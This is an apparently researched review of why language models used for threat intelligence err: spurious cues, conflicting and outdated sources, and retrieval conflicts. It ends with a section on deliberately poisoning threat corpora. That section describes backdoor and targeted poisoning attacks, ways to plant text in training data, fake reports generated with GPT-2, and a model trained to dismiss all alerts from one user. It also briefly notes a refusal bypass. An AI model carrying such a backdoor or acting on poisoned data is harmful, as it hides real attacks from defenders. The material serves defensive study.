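Microsoft's monthly Patch Tuesday bulletins often list many CVEs under one product, such as Windows Server. Meng and colleagues describe a pipeline that took in one such bulletin and a threat report citing PrintNightmare (CVE-2021-34527), a flaw in the Windows print service. GPT-5 inferred that attackers had exploited all the listed CVEs in the same campaign.

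GPT-5 misread the retrieved bulletin, taking a list of flaws as a claim that attackers exploit them together. This isn't confounding, because Microsoft's release schedule explains why the flaws share a page but doesn't make attackers combine them. Nobody had fine-tuned GPT-5 on the bulletin, but training on it could plausibly cause a similar error, since it would put many CVE numbers close to the word "exploited". Such an error could affect many flaws at once. Meng and colleagues warn that a model might treat every patch in Microsoft's June 2025 release as equally urgent. That release, another of their examples, covered 65 CVEs, including a zero-day (a flaw that attackers were using before the fix came out).

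Reused IoCs mislead in several ways, only some of which involve a confounder. If two gangs rent servers from the same company, the same IP address will turn up in both gangs' attacks, and the shared provider is the confounder. The number of feeds that mention an address can also be confounded. Meng and colleagues point out that repeated appearances may reflect broad surveillance coverage, and coverage probably follows popular products, as journalism does. Confounding doesn't explain another error they describe, in which a model got the dates wrong and listed command servers from 2021 as signs of a 2024 campaign, although the advisory said the attackers no longer used them.

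The link between a tool such as Mimikatz and a group that uses it is real but weak. If a group uses Mimikatz in 90% of its intrusions and everyone else uses it in 60%, finding it multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by only 1.5. For a group that carries out 2% of all intrusions, the probability rises to about 3%. A model that confidently names the group has failed to account for everyone else who uses the tool. Meng and colleagues class such cases as "confounding factors", which stretches the term, because no third factor is needed to explain the error.

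Another of their cases fits the strict sense of confounding better. An attribution pipeline merged a campaign against F5's BIG-IP network devices (CVE-2022-1388) with a different actor's intrusion. Both attackers had used the same public exploit script and, for a time, the same IP addresses at a "bulletproof" host, a company that tolerates criminal customers. The script and the host were common causes of the similarity. But part of the similarity was deception, because one group had deliberately imitated the other's working rhythm and header patterns.

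ATT&CK's stages cause another problem. The catalogue lists tactics roughly in the order of an attack, from initial access to impact, but real attackers skip stages, repeat them or stop early. Meng and colleagues report a pipeline that assigned two campaigns to one actor because both matched the sequence of initial access, execution and lateral movement. Both campaigns used Follina (CVE-2022-30190), a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool, but one began with Office documents and the other with HTML smuggling, which hides a malicious file inside a web page. They also had different command servers and targets, and a manual review found two separate groups.

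Here the model treats a classification system as a description of cause and effect. This can distort forecasts if the model treats data theft as inevitable once an attacker has gained higher privileges. The training data may reinforce this error, since analysts probably write their longest reports about the intrusions that went furthest.

Meng and colleagues inferred the reasons for these failures by inspecting them. They didn't train one model with the suspect records and another without them, which would be necessary to show that training data caused a particular error. Other researchers have run such experiments, mostly outside security.

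### Planting a false cue

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested how little confounding is enough to teach a model a false predictor. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model. The team tested five models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, including film reviews and financial texts. They inserted irrelevant tokens, such as dates, country names or HTML tags, only into training texts with one particular label.

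In one test, the team inserted a single date at a random position in every training text of one class, then added a date to all 25,000 test texts from both classes. The base model had divided the test texts 14,003 to 10,997. After training, the model based its answers almost entirely on the irrelevant date instead of the text's content: it put 24,686 texts (98.7%) in class 0 when the training dates were in class 0, and 24,488 (98.0%) in class 1 when they were in class 1.

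The cue in that test was perfectly reliable because no text from the other class contained it. Cues in real threat data are rarely that reliable, and reporting volume in the invented example is much less so. But Mateos Salles and colleagues also tested weaker versions. On film reviews, with the smallest model and a single token in half the samples, accuracy rose sharply on test texts that contained the cue and stayed mostly flat on clean ones, so a developer who tested only on clean text would have seen little wrong.

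The effect of adapter rank depended on the number of inserted tokens. With one token per text, a higher rank made the model rely more on the cue. When the team inserted tokens amounting to 10% of each affected text's length, again in half the samples, a higher rank generally made the model rely on them less. A developer therefore can't assume that either a small or a large adapter will be safe. The reliance on inserted tokens persisted in larger models and with longer training.

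Mateos Salles and colleagues define a token as spurious if knowing that it is present leaves much less uncertainty about the label than knowing that other tokens are present. A word like "dreadful" in a film review might also meet this definition, and they accept that some of these links between tokens and labels are meaningful. Counting how often words appear with each label can't separate good predictors from false ones. That requires knowledge from outside the dataset, or a test that changes the cue and keeps everything else the same.

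*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a more natural cue, the mention of ambiance in a review. Llama 3 8B Instruct learned to rate the sentiment of reviews from 0 to 4, using training data in which a mention of ambiance went with a higher score. The model's accuracy fell on test data that reversed this link. The experimenters then trained another copy with an added instruction to give such reviews higher scores. The best version of this instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy on the same test data. One likely reason is that the instruction already accounted for the link, so training did less to encode it in the weights.

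False cues can be sentence patterns as well as words. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such cues in text classifiers, sorts candidates into lexical, structural and relational patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied a structural cue by building training data that tied sentence patterns to subject areas. OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters then did worse on questions about entities, with a mean score of 0.51. The same weakness helped bypass refusals in OLMo-2 and GPT-4o. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm which data those models were trained on.

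Alerts about active attacks are written differently from routine database entries, so a model could learn to associate the alert style with exploitation. It might then assign a higher probability of exploitation to a harmless flaw described in that style. Nobody seems to have tested this, but rewriting the same facts in both styles would be an easy test.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning itself makes models depend on false predictors. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) compared trained misinformation detectors with language models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The trained detectors learned to use sentiment as a proxy for whether a story was authentic, and their test performance fell as training continued. The untuned models were much more robust to inserted shortcuts but were generally limited at detecting misinformation.

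These errors can also look reliable. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of spurious correlations and found that they induce confident, consistent errors. Larger models still made these errors, and common hallucination detectors missed them because they look for low confidence or for answers that change between attempts. A model that has learned that heavy coverage means danger will probably give the same wrong answer each time it is asked the same question.

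### Shortcuts in vulnerability detectors

The closest evidence from security comes from models that read source code and decide whether it contains a flaw. Arp and colleagues (2022) gave early evidence that such models can predict labels from artefacts in the code without solving the security problem. When Risse and Böhme (2023) prepared the widely used VulDeePecker dataset for *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, they found and replaced tokens that blatantly gave away the label, such as a comment containing the word "bad" above a vulnerable function.

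They then fine-tuned six leading detectors, all language models pretrained on code, and tested them on functions changed in eleven ways that didn't affect what the code does, such as renaming a function, adding white space or inserting a comment. The average loss was small, at 0.025 in accuracy on one dataset and 0.043 in F1 on VulDeePecker. Making the same kind of change in the training data recovered about two-thirds of the loss. But when the training and test changes differed, the models did even worse than with unchanged training data, apparently because they had learned to ignore only the kind of change they were trained on.

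For a harder test, Risse and Böhme paired about 13,100 functions labelled as vulnerable with their patched versions. The six detectors reached up to 70% accuracy on the standard benchmark, but none could tell the vulnerable versions from the patched ones, and their average accuracy on the pairs was worse than guessing. A patch often changes only a line or two, and the models' predictions must have depended mainly on the code it left unchanged. Some of the labels were wrong, which lowers the best achievable score, but label errors alone don't explain a result below chance.

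In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurs in a function. This left out word order and code structure, and with them almost everything that could reveal a flaw. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts only |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 |
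| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Classifiers based on word counts scored close to the best systems on BigVul and Devign but failed on DiverseVul, which may contain fewer usable shortcuts. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that a model could score nearly as well by using these cues, not that the leading detectors use them. Word counts also carry some legitimate signal, since a function that calls a dangerous memory routine is more likely to have a memory error.

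Their manual check strengthens the case. Two researchers examined 300 functions labelled as vulnerable and confirmed a flaw in 151, but they couldn't establish any of those flaws from the function alone. One function, from TensorFlow Lite, divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if the number is zero, but whether it can be zero depends on code elsewhere. A detector given only the function lacks the information for a sound decision, so a high score must come partly from something else. The datasets contain mainly C code, so the finding may not hold for other languages.

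A model may learn to predict vulnerabilities from names. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) proposes variable names and API names (the names of library functions that the code calls) as spurious features, and tests for them by changing the names without changing what the program does. It notes that such correlations often hold in the training data but not in projects the model hasn't seen. For example, one programming team's habits may correlate with its mistakes, while another team with the same habits makes different mistakes.

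### When a non-causal feature forecasts well

A forecaster doesn't always need to know the causes. A barometer helps predict rain even though it doesn't cause the rain. Reporting volume works the same way in the invented example, as long as new vulnerabilities arrive in the same mixture as the old ones. Attackers will then exploit 13.7% of the heavily reported flaws, as the model forecasts. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random exploited flaw above a random unexploited one (counting ties as half), is 0.73. If nobody has recorded which products are popular, removing reporting volume from the model would make the average forecast worse.

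The model's forecasts stay accurate as long as the rate of exploitation at each level of reporting is the same in training and in use. That rate can change even if attackers behave as before. Suppose automated blogs raise the share of flaws in obscure products that get heavy coverage from 10% to 50%. The number of heavily reported flaws would rise from 240 to 560. Attackers would exploit 36 of them, or 6.4%, but the model would still forecast 13.7%.

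The model also fails for users whose systems differ from the training set. In a hospital department that runs only obscure software, the true exploitation rate is 1%, but the model's forecasts would average 3.2%. Its ranking wouldn't help the department decide what to patch first, because reporting is unrelated to exploitation within that group and the AUC is 0.5. A vendor could still truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.73.

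Real reporting is often a better predictor than in this example, because journalists write about a flaw after attackers have used it, which makes coverage a symptom of exploitation. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) explains that a model that relies on symptoms can fail if someone intervenes on them. If a vendor persuades the press not to cover a flaw, the predicted risk falls but the actual risk remains. An attacker could also distract defenders by paying for articles about a harmless flaw. A feature that causes exploitation, such as whether an attacker can reach the system without a password, is less prone to this problem because changing it also changes the risk.

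The patched functions in Risse and Böhme's test are a real example of such an intervention. A detector might learn that code for parsing video files often contains flaws, and a team could sensibly use the detector to choose which functions to review. After a programmer repairs one of these functions, it still parses video files, so the detector may well still label it vulnerable.

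## What a model learns from sources that disagree

If one article in a corpus says attackers have exploited a flaw and another says they haven't, training raises the probability of each claim in the context where it appears, without comparing the articles to check whether both can be true. Which claim the model is more likely to produce later depends on how often each appears in the corpus and on whether anything in the surrounding text distinguishes them.

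### Ten reports about one flaw

Suppose ten articles describe the same vulnerability in exactly the same words, up to the point where the author states whether attackers have exploited it. Three authors write "exploited" and seven write "unexploited". If the model gives "exploited" a probability of *p* and "unexploited" the rest, its average loss at that point is

$$L(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$$

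Each positive article raises the model's score for "exploited" in proportion to 1 − *p*, and each negative article lowers it in proportion to *p*. These effects cancel when 3(1 − *p*) = 7*p*, which gives *p* = 0.3. The loss there is about 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and more training can't lower it because the ten contexts are identical. The loss is higher when the model is nearly certain either way, reaching 1.39 at *p* = 0.01 and 3.23 at *p* = 0.99.

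Now ten websites repost one of the negative articles. Only three of the twenty articles are positive, so the best probability falls to 0.15, although the flaw hasn't changed and nobody has investigated it again. The lowest possible loss also falls, from 0.61 to 0.42, so a developer who watches only the loss would see an improvement.

Dates can remove the conflict. If all seven original negative articles came out before the first attack and all three positive ones came out after it, every article was correct when published. A model that uses the date can put the probability near 0 before the attack and near 1 afterwards, and its loss on the ten articles approaches zero. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats facts as functions of time that stay constant for an interval and then change. But this requires the original publication dates. If the ten reposts went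 up after the attack and carry only their own dates, the model trains on three positive and ten negative articles from that period, and its best estimate for a flaw that attackers are exploiting is 23%.

### From the example to a real model

A real model only approximates these figures. Its training data almost never contains ten identical contexts, and the model uses the same weights for every flaw, so articles about other products also shift its answer about this one. It starts from what it learned in pretraining, and the developer usually stops training long before the loss on any particular sentence reaches its minimum.

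A large model can also get below the 0.61 floor by memorising which article reached which verdict, using differences in layout, tone and vocabulary to tell real articles apart. Its answer to a new question may then depend on which article the question resembles, so two analysts who word the same question differently might get opposite answers.

The output also depends on how a program chooses words from the model's probabilities. If it samples at random and the model has learned a probability of 0.3 for "exploited", about three runs in ten will produce that word. If it always takes the most likely word, every run will produce "unexploited", and the user won't see that the sources disagreed. The ten reposts wouldn't change that output, but with random sampling they would raise the share of runs that produce "unexploited" from 70% to 85%, making the model look more confident.

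Researchers have tested parts of this account by training models on conflicting statements from mathematics, invented biographies and general knowledge. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on threat data, so applying the results to vulnerabilities and attackers is inference.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

The closest match to the ten-report example is in Krestnikov (2026). *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the wrong answers to each type of problem followed a single false rule, the models did almost exactly that, and one with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of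 the probability. When the errors were random, a model of the same size gave it 59.0%.

So the correct answer had a modest advantage over scattered errors but usually none over consistent ones. The correct solution did hold 55.6% against one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

Krestnikov first reported a much larger effect, because the first version of the paper compared the correct solution with only one wrong one. If half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among five errors, a model that copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 10% to each wrong one. It therefore rates the correct solution higher in every comparison without favouring the truth. In these one-to-one comparisons, the 86-million-parameter model was right 87.4% of the time. A security benchmark in which a model chooses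 between the right weakness type and one wrong type could overstate the model's ability in the same way.

When the errors were consistent, the model tended to prefer the more frequent answer even if it was false. With 60% of the training solutions following the false rule, the model gave the false answer the higher probability in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. In threat data, typing errors are probably inconsistent, but a vendor that always underrates its own flaws, or a press release that fifty sites reword, produces consistent errors. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger.

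In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that had already learned the facts, and continued their pretraining on true and false statements about 52 items, such as the capital of France or the atomic number of gold. The statements imitated news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other styles.

| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false fact |
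|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

As the false text increased, the models gave more wrong answers, but the share of answers matching neither option hardly changed, typically staying between a quarter and a third. The answers changed abruptly after long periods of staying the same. With entirely false text, a shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens, whereas a security corpus contains billions. But the new text contained only these statements. Other material in a real corpus would dilute them, and the experiment doesn't show how much that would weaken the effect.

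In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied how conflicting training data affects predictions inside a model. They continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as their university. Control models were trained on only one version of each biography. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both the control model and the model trained on conflicting biographies became steadily more certain of the next word from layer to layer until about layer 40. After that, the control model continued towards certainty, while the other became uncertain again as probability moved to the competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern.

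This result and Churina and colleagues' finding that indecision stayed flat seem to conflict because the two teams measured different things. A model that gives one university a 55% probability and another 45% is very uncertain by Pham and colleagues' measure, but if it answers a question with the likelier name, Churina and colleagues would count that as a definite answer.

Pham and colleagues could often flip a model's answer by replacing part of its internal activity with activity from another run. With the invented biographies, their best intervention on whole attention layers succeeded in roughly 60% to 70% of cases for three of the models. With real facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint, the best success rates for the four models ranged from 14% to 43%. Repairing conflicting threat knowledge in the weights therefore looks less promising, since threat records resemble the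 real facts more than the biographies.

### Which source wins

A model that learned which sources to rely on could do better than one that only counted how often each claim appeared. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of details and five texts in another style gave different details. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of tests against novels and 60.7% against social media. It favored correctly spelled texts over poorly spelled ones in 59.5% of tests. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports.

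A second experiment suggests that these sensible-looking preferences come from how often a source agrees with other texts. The team attributed the claims to invented newspapers and added texts that agreed with one group of newspapers more often than the other. On new conflicts with a single text on each side, the model then favoured the group that had more often agreed with the majority. It could learn this even when the groups differed only in whether their issue numbers were above or below 1,000. When the added texts supported novels over newspapers by nine to one, the model's original preference for newspapers reversed.

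The model had learned which sources agree with the rest of the corpus. Agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if the other sources are independent and mostly right. If bloggers copy a vendor's advisories, that vendor will look well supported, while a researcher whose correction nobody copies will look like an outlier. The harm from the ten reposts could therefore spread from one flaw to every later claim by the same source.

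*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such learning changes how a model takes in new text. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the aliases. The training data also contained definitions linking aliases to names. Definitions that matched the answers began with one random string, and those that contradicted the answers began with another.

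In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. It then answered questions about those aliases better if their definitions had included the reliable string. The effect was small but significant, became noticeable at one billion parameters, and grew with model size. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. In one test, the model did better with definitions that included a string it had never seen than with those that included the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues are unsure why.

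The researchers also tested strings that were imperfect guides to whether a definition was true. When a string was still a strong guide, the model absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source. A rare mistake in a respected threat feed could therefore influence a model more than an accurate correction on an obscure blog.

In both experiments, the researchers supplied plenty of evidence about which source agreed with the other data. A threat corpus often lacks such evidence, because crawled pages lose the record of who published them and few claims are ever confirmed or refuted. Meng and colleagues produced the only result here on threat data, by asking already-trained models to score the reliability of sources. GPT-5 reached an AUC of 0.91, while seven security-specialised models ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. The two groups differ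 in much besides their training data, so the test doesn't show that security training made the specialised models worse at judging sources. It also measures how well a model rates sources when asked, which may differ from how it weighted them during training.

### Corrections and new facts

When a vendor corrects an advisory, the corpus gains the new version but usually keeps the old one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested a more controlled version of this in *The Future of Facts*. They fine-tuned eight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. Then they changed the answers and trained only on the new versions. The models almost always gave the new answer to open questions and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked whether a particular answer was correct.

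No training sentence had stated that the old answer was wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that the same is often true of real updates, because a writer who announces a new fact rarely mentions the one it replaces. Suppose a vendor first names version 2.1 as the fixed version and later replaces it with 2.2. A model might answer "2.2" when asked which version to install, but "yes" when asked whether 2.1 is safe. A developer who tested only the first question would conclude that the update had worked.

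The amount of text also affects a model's ability to recognise a correct answer differently from its ability to produce one. In all eight models, recognition developed first and survived later training on unrelated facts better. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which get progressively less coverage. For obscure products such as the hospital's billing software, a model may recognise a fact that it could not produce.

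Explicit dates help a model keep old and new versions of a fact apart. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) trained models on old and new facts along with the period when each was true. After continued pretraining, the model scored 0.782 at giving the old fact when the question named the earlier period. A modified form of preference tuning raised this to 0.954. Ordinary preference tuning lowered the combined score for old and new facts. The better and worse answers in most training pairs differed only in style, so this tuning suppressed knowledge the model had just gained.

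Fine-tuning also has a problem with facts that are new to the model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the proportion of new facts in a set of questions and answers. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than those that fitted its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its false answers to questions about its older knowledge increased linearly. Because of results like this, Weerawardhena and colleagues avoided teaching their security model new facts during fine-tuning.

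*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly reduced its accuracy on people from pretraining, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts back in helped only partly. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), earlier researchers found that newly learned names became more probable in unrelated contexts. A security team that fine-tunes a model on last week's reports about a new criminal group might therefore find that the model attributes other intrusions to that group. This is speculative, but the team could test it by asking the model about older attacks before and after the update.

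*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered facts, such as Paris being the capital of Germany. For facts the model hadn't already memorised, 55.6% of its answers gave the altered version and 37.2% gave neither version. The other 7.1% were correct, even though the model had previously got those facts wrong and had just been trained on false versions of them. A developer who adds a corrected record can't assume that the model will replace the old fact with the new one and change nothing else.

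### When a retrieved document contradicts the weights

Retrieval puts the newest advisory in the prompt, but the model may still give the older answer from its weights. Studies disagree about how often this happens. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites some findings that models rely too much on stored knowledge and others that they usually follow the document. One study it covers found that models readily followed a coherent document when it was the only evidence, but favoured their stored answer when the prompt also contained evidence for it.

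The way a false claim is presented affects how likely a model is to repeat it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) put false claims about capital cities into the prompts of 31 models. Replacing a single false sentence with a coherent passage raised the probability of the false answer in every model, by a median of 0.19. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also describes models as almost inevitably repeating the false answer from a coherent passage. A model may therefore repeat an error from a well-written advisory even if it learned the correct fact in training, and it may keep repeating an error it learned in training if the prompt contains only a terse correction.

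Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 had the largest drop of any model on tasks that depend on a document in the prompt. It scored about 31 points lower when the document contradicted its stored knowledge in an implausible way than when there was no conflict. This is a problem for security because a real report can sound implausible. Zerologon, for example, was a flaw that let a login protocol accept a string of zeros as proof of identity.

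Facts that change often may be the hardest to update. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. Retrieval has the most to offer for facts that change regularly, such as whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or which address a gang is using. The finding comes from general questions, so a test on dated vulnerability records would be useful.

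Two retrieved documents can also contradict each other. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), models sometimes gave an outdated answer even though the correction was in the prompt. The experimenters replaced an unrelated statement with the outdated one, keeping the length the same, and accuracy fell for both models tested. Whenever this turned a right answer into a harmful error, the model had chosen the outdated value.

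A document's source also has some influence here. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. The ten reposts might therefore also affect a retrieval system if it puts several of them into one prompt.

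### When disagreement is useful

Removing contradictions from a corpus can do more harm than leaving them in. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that had to answer from a shared store of notes. When the store held one uncontradicted false note, the models repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. When the store also held a true note, they gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 46. With three or more false notes and one true note, they gave only the false answer in 42% of tests.

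The notes were in the prompt, so this doesn't show what training on them would do. Still, Krestnikov's results suggest the same conclusion, since the models had no general defence against a consistent error. A developer who resolves every conflict by keeping the most common version would delete the true report whenever it is in the minority, leaving only the error in the training data.

A model can also be right to divide probability between conflicting answers. If nobody knows whether attackers have exploited a flaw, a model that gives exploitation a probability of 0.3 is more useful than one that is certain and wrong. But the ten articles may not contain the facts that determine whether 0.3 is the right number.

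| How the ten reports came about | Right probability of exploitation |
|---|---|
| They concern ten different flaws with the same description | 30% for another such flaw |
| They are independent verdicts on one flaw, each right 80% of the time, with even odds beforehand | 0.4% |
| Each investigator finds a real attack 30% of the time and never reports a false one | 100% |
| The seven negative reports came before the first attack | 100% now, 0% then |

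In the second case, each report shifts the odds by a factor of four, so the four extra negative reports make the odds 256 to 1 against exploitation. The third case is probably closer to how security works. An author who writes "unexploited" usually means that nobody has seen an attack, so one confirmed attack outweighs any number of such reports. Three positive reports in ten are then what one would expect if attackers are exploiting the flaw.

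Minimizing the training loss leads to 0.3 in all of these cases if the text gives no dates or sources. The damage comes from losing the information that distinguishes them. With dates, authors and some record of who copied whom, the same disagreement would be useful evidence.

A model may have the right probability but not express it in its answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with a third option, "can't be answered", which was correct because the prompts didn't contain enough information to settle the conflict. When the claims had no named source, Qwen2.5 32B assigned that option an average probability of 59.4%, but OLMo-2 32B assigned it 0.2%.

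## Deliberate poisoning of threat corpora

An attacker who plants false text in training data can choose which claim to contradict, how often and in what style, whereas honest contradictions arise wherever people happen to disagree. Since training favours claims that more texts repeat, the planted text could plausibly change a model's answers. How well this works depends on what the attacker wants and how much of the training data they can reach.

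### What an attacker might want

Suppose a ransomware gang plans to break into a hospital through a flaw in its billing software. The gang would want the hospital's language model to classify the flaw as harmless, or to dismiss the alerts the break-in triggers. If a researcher has already published a correct warning, the gang could try to discredit it. More crudely, the gang could try to make the model so unreliable that the security team stops using it.

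Khurana, Mittal and Joshi (2018) described several kinds of planted claim in *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems*. An attacker can report a flaw that doesn't exist, such as an invented memory error in Firefox, so that defenders waste effort on it. An attacker can also misdescribe a real flaw so that defenders guard against the wrong thing. A claim that a real flaw doesn't exist, which Khurana and colleagues call "negative" intelligence, makes a system less confident in a true report.

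A hospital that receives a false alarm about a Firefox flaw has a reason to investigate and may discover that the flaw isn't there, whereas a false all-clear gives nobody a reason to check. General unreliability is the easiest fault to notice, because ordinary tests would reveal it before the developer released the model. A careful attacker therefore has good reason to change as little as possible.

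In *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Xi, Du and colleagues (2023) studied attacks on models that answer questions using a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a piece of malware and its remedy. They defined two kinds of attack, both meant to have little effect on questions outside the attacker's target. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants certain questions answered wrongly, and any wrong answer will do. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants one particular answer whenever a question contains a certain pattern. In their example, every question about malware that attacks BusyBox, a software toolkit, gets the advice to reset passwords, which is the right remedy for the malware Mirai but useless against another kind, BrickerBot.

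### Ways in

In their survey of fine-tuning attacks, Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. An attacker may be able to add training data, edit a model's weights, publish an adapter that others download and attach to a model, or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. They report that most research assumes access to training data. The main ways to poison a threat corpus differ in how much control they give the attacker.

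| Way in | What the attacker controls | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Open reports, blogs and forums | The text of some documents | A crawler finds them and the filters keep them |
| Community feeds and malware-sharing sites | Some of the submissions | The operator or other users accept them |
| Shared training datasets | Both the questions and the answers | A developer chooses the dataset |
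| Published fine-tuned models and adapters | The whole fine-tuning process | A security team installs the result |

Attackers can easily plant text on the open web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training corpus. A specialised corpus is harder to poison in one respect, because filtering can remove most of the collected text. Cisco's pipeline for Foundation-Sec-8B discarded more than 99% of its raw data. But a well-written planted report could pass the filters, and because Cisco repeated good text on attackers' techniques, the model might even have trained on the report several times.

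An attacker doesn't need complete knowledge of the target system. Xi and colleagues designed attacks in which the attacker had only part of the knowledge graph and didn't know the model's training questions. These attacks made a medical system recommend the attacker's chosen treatment in more than 97% of attempts, without affecting its answers to other questions. In some versions, the attacker also planted misleading evidence for the analyst to include in the question, for example by giving malware extra behaviour. This part isn't data poisoning, because it changes what the analyst asks.

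A backdoor works only if its trigger appears in the model's input after deployment, so the attacker needs some influence over the alerts or documents the model reads. A false fact doesn't require this. If the model has learned that the billing flaw is harmless, it will give the wrong answer when the hospital asks about it, with no further action by the gang.

### Fake threat reports

Khurana and colleagues responded to the threat by building a program that scored the credibility of Reddit posts. Graduate students had labelled the posts as credible or not, and the program matched their labels 71.5% of the time on a set with similar numbers of each. But these were ordinary posts that nobody had written to fool the program. Its strongest clues included the post's length, the reputation of the sites it linked to and the author's standing on Reddit, all of which a patient attacker could imitate.

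Even a good reputation check can fail if the attacker takes over a trusted account. In 2013 somebody used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. Khurana and colleagues put the resulting fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at nearly 1%, or $136.5 billion.

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether a language model could write false reports that professionals would believe. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports about attackers. They gave it the first sentence of a real text and had it write the rest. The results mixed true and false statements, and one placed a Chinese state hacking group in Moscow.

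Ten security professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, each labelled 56 texts as true or fake. Half the texts were fake, and the participants couldn't look anything up.

| | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 |
| Fake texts | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the real texts, labelling 426 of the 560 texts as true. Picking 426 texts at random would have included about 213 of each kind, so the professionals had almost no ability to tell them apart. Their accuracy was 47.5%. Ranade and colleagues also give a figure of 36.8%, which doesn't match their table.

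A working analyst could look up where a hacking group is based and would probably catch that error quickly. Because the test banned searching, it is a poor measure of how often fakes would fool a security team. It is a better model of a training pipeline, since a relevance filter doesn't look anything up either. The professionals were best at spotting fakes with clumsy language, and they tended to believe fluent ones even when the products and attacks mentioned were unrelated. GPT-2 had 117 million parameters, and larger models write more fluently, so clumsy language has probably become a less useful clue.

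Ranade and colleagues then ran a fake report about the 2020 SolarWinds attack through a program that extracts facts for a knowledge graph. When they queried the graph for the attackers' techniques, it returned two from real reports and two from the fake one, so the program hadn't rejected the false claims. But they gave the program the report directly, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get a fake into a source that the program reads. They also didn't train a language model on the fakes, so the experiment doesn't show how many fakes would change such a model's answers.

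### One hundred mislabelled alerts

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, trained language models on poisoned security data. They imagined a team that protects critical infrastructure and uses a model to sort security alerts. The team replaces its model with a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, but whoever made that version trained it to dismiss every alert from a user called Alice.

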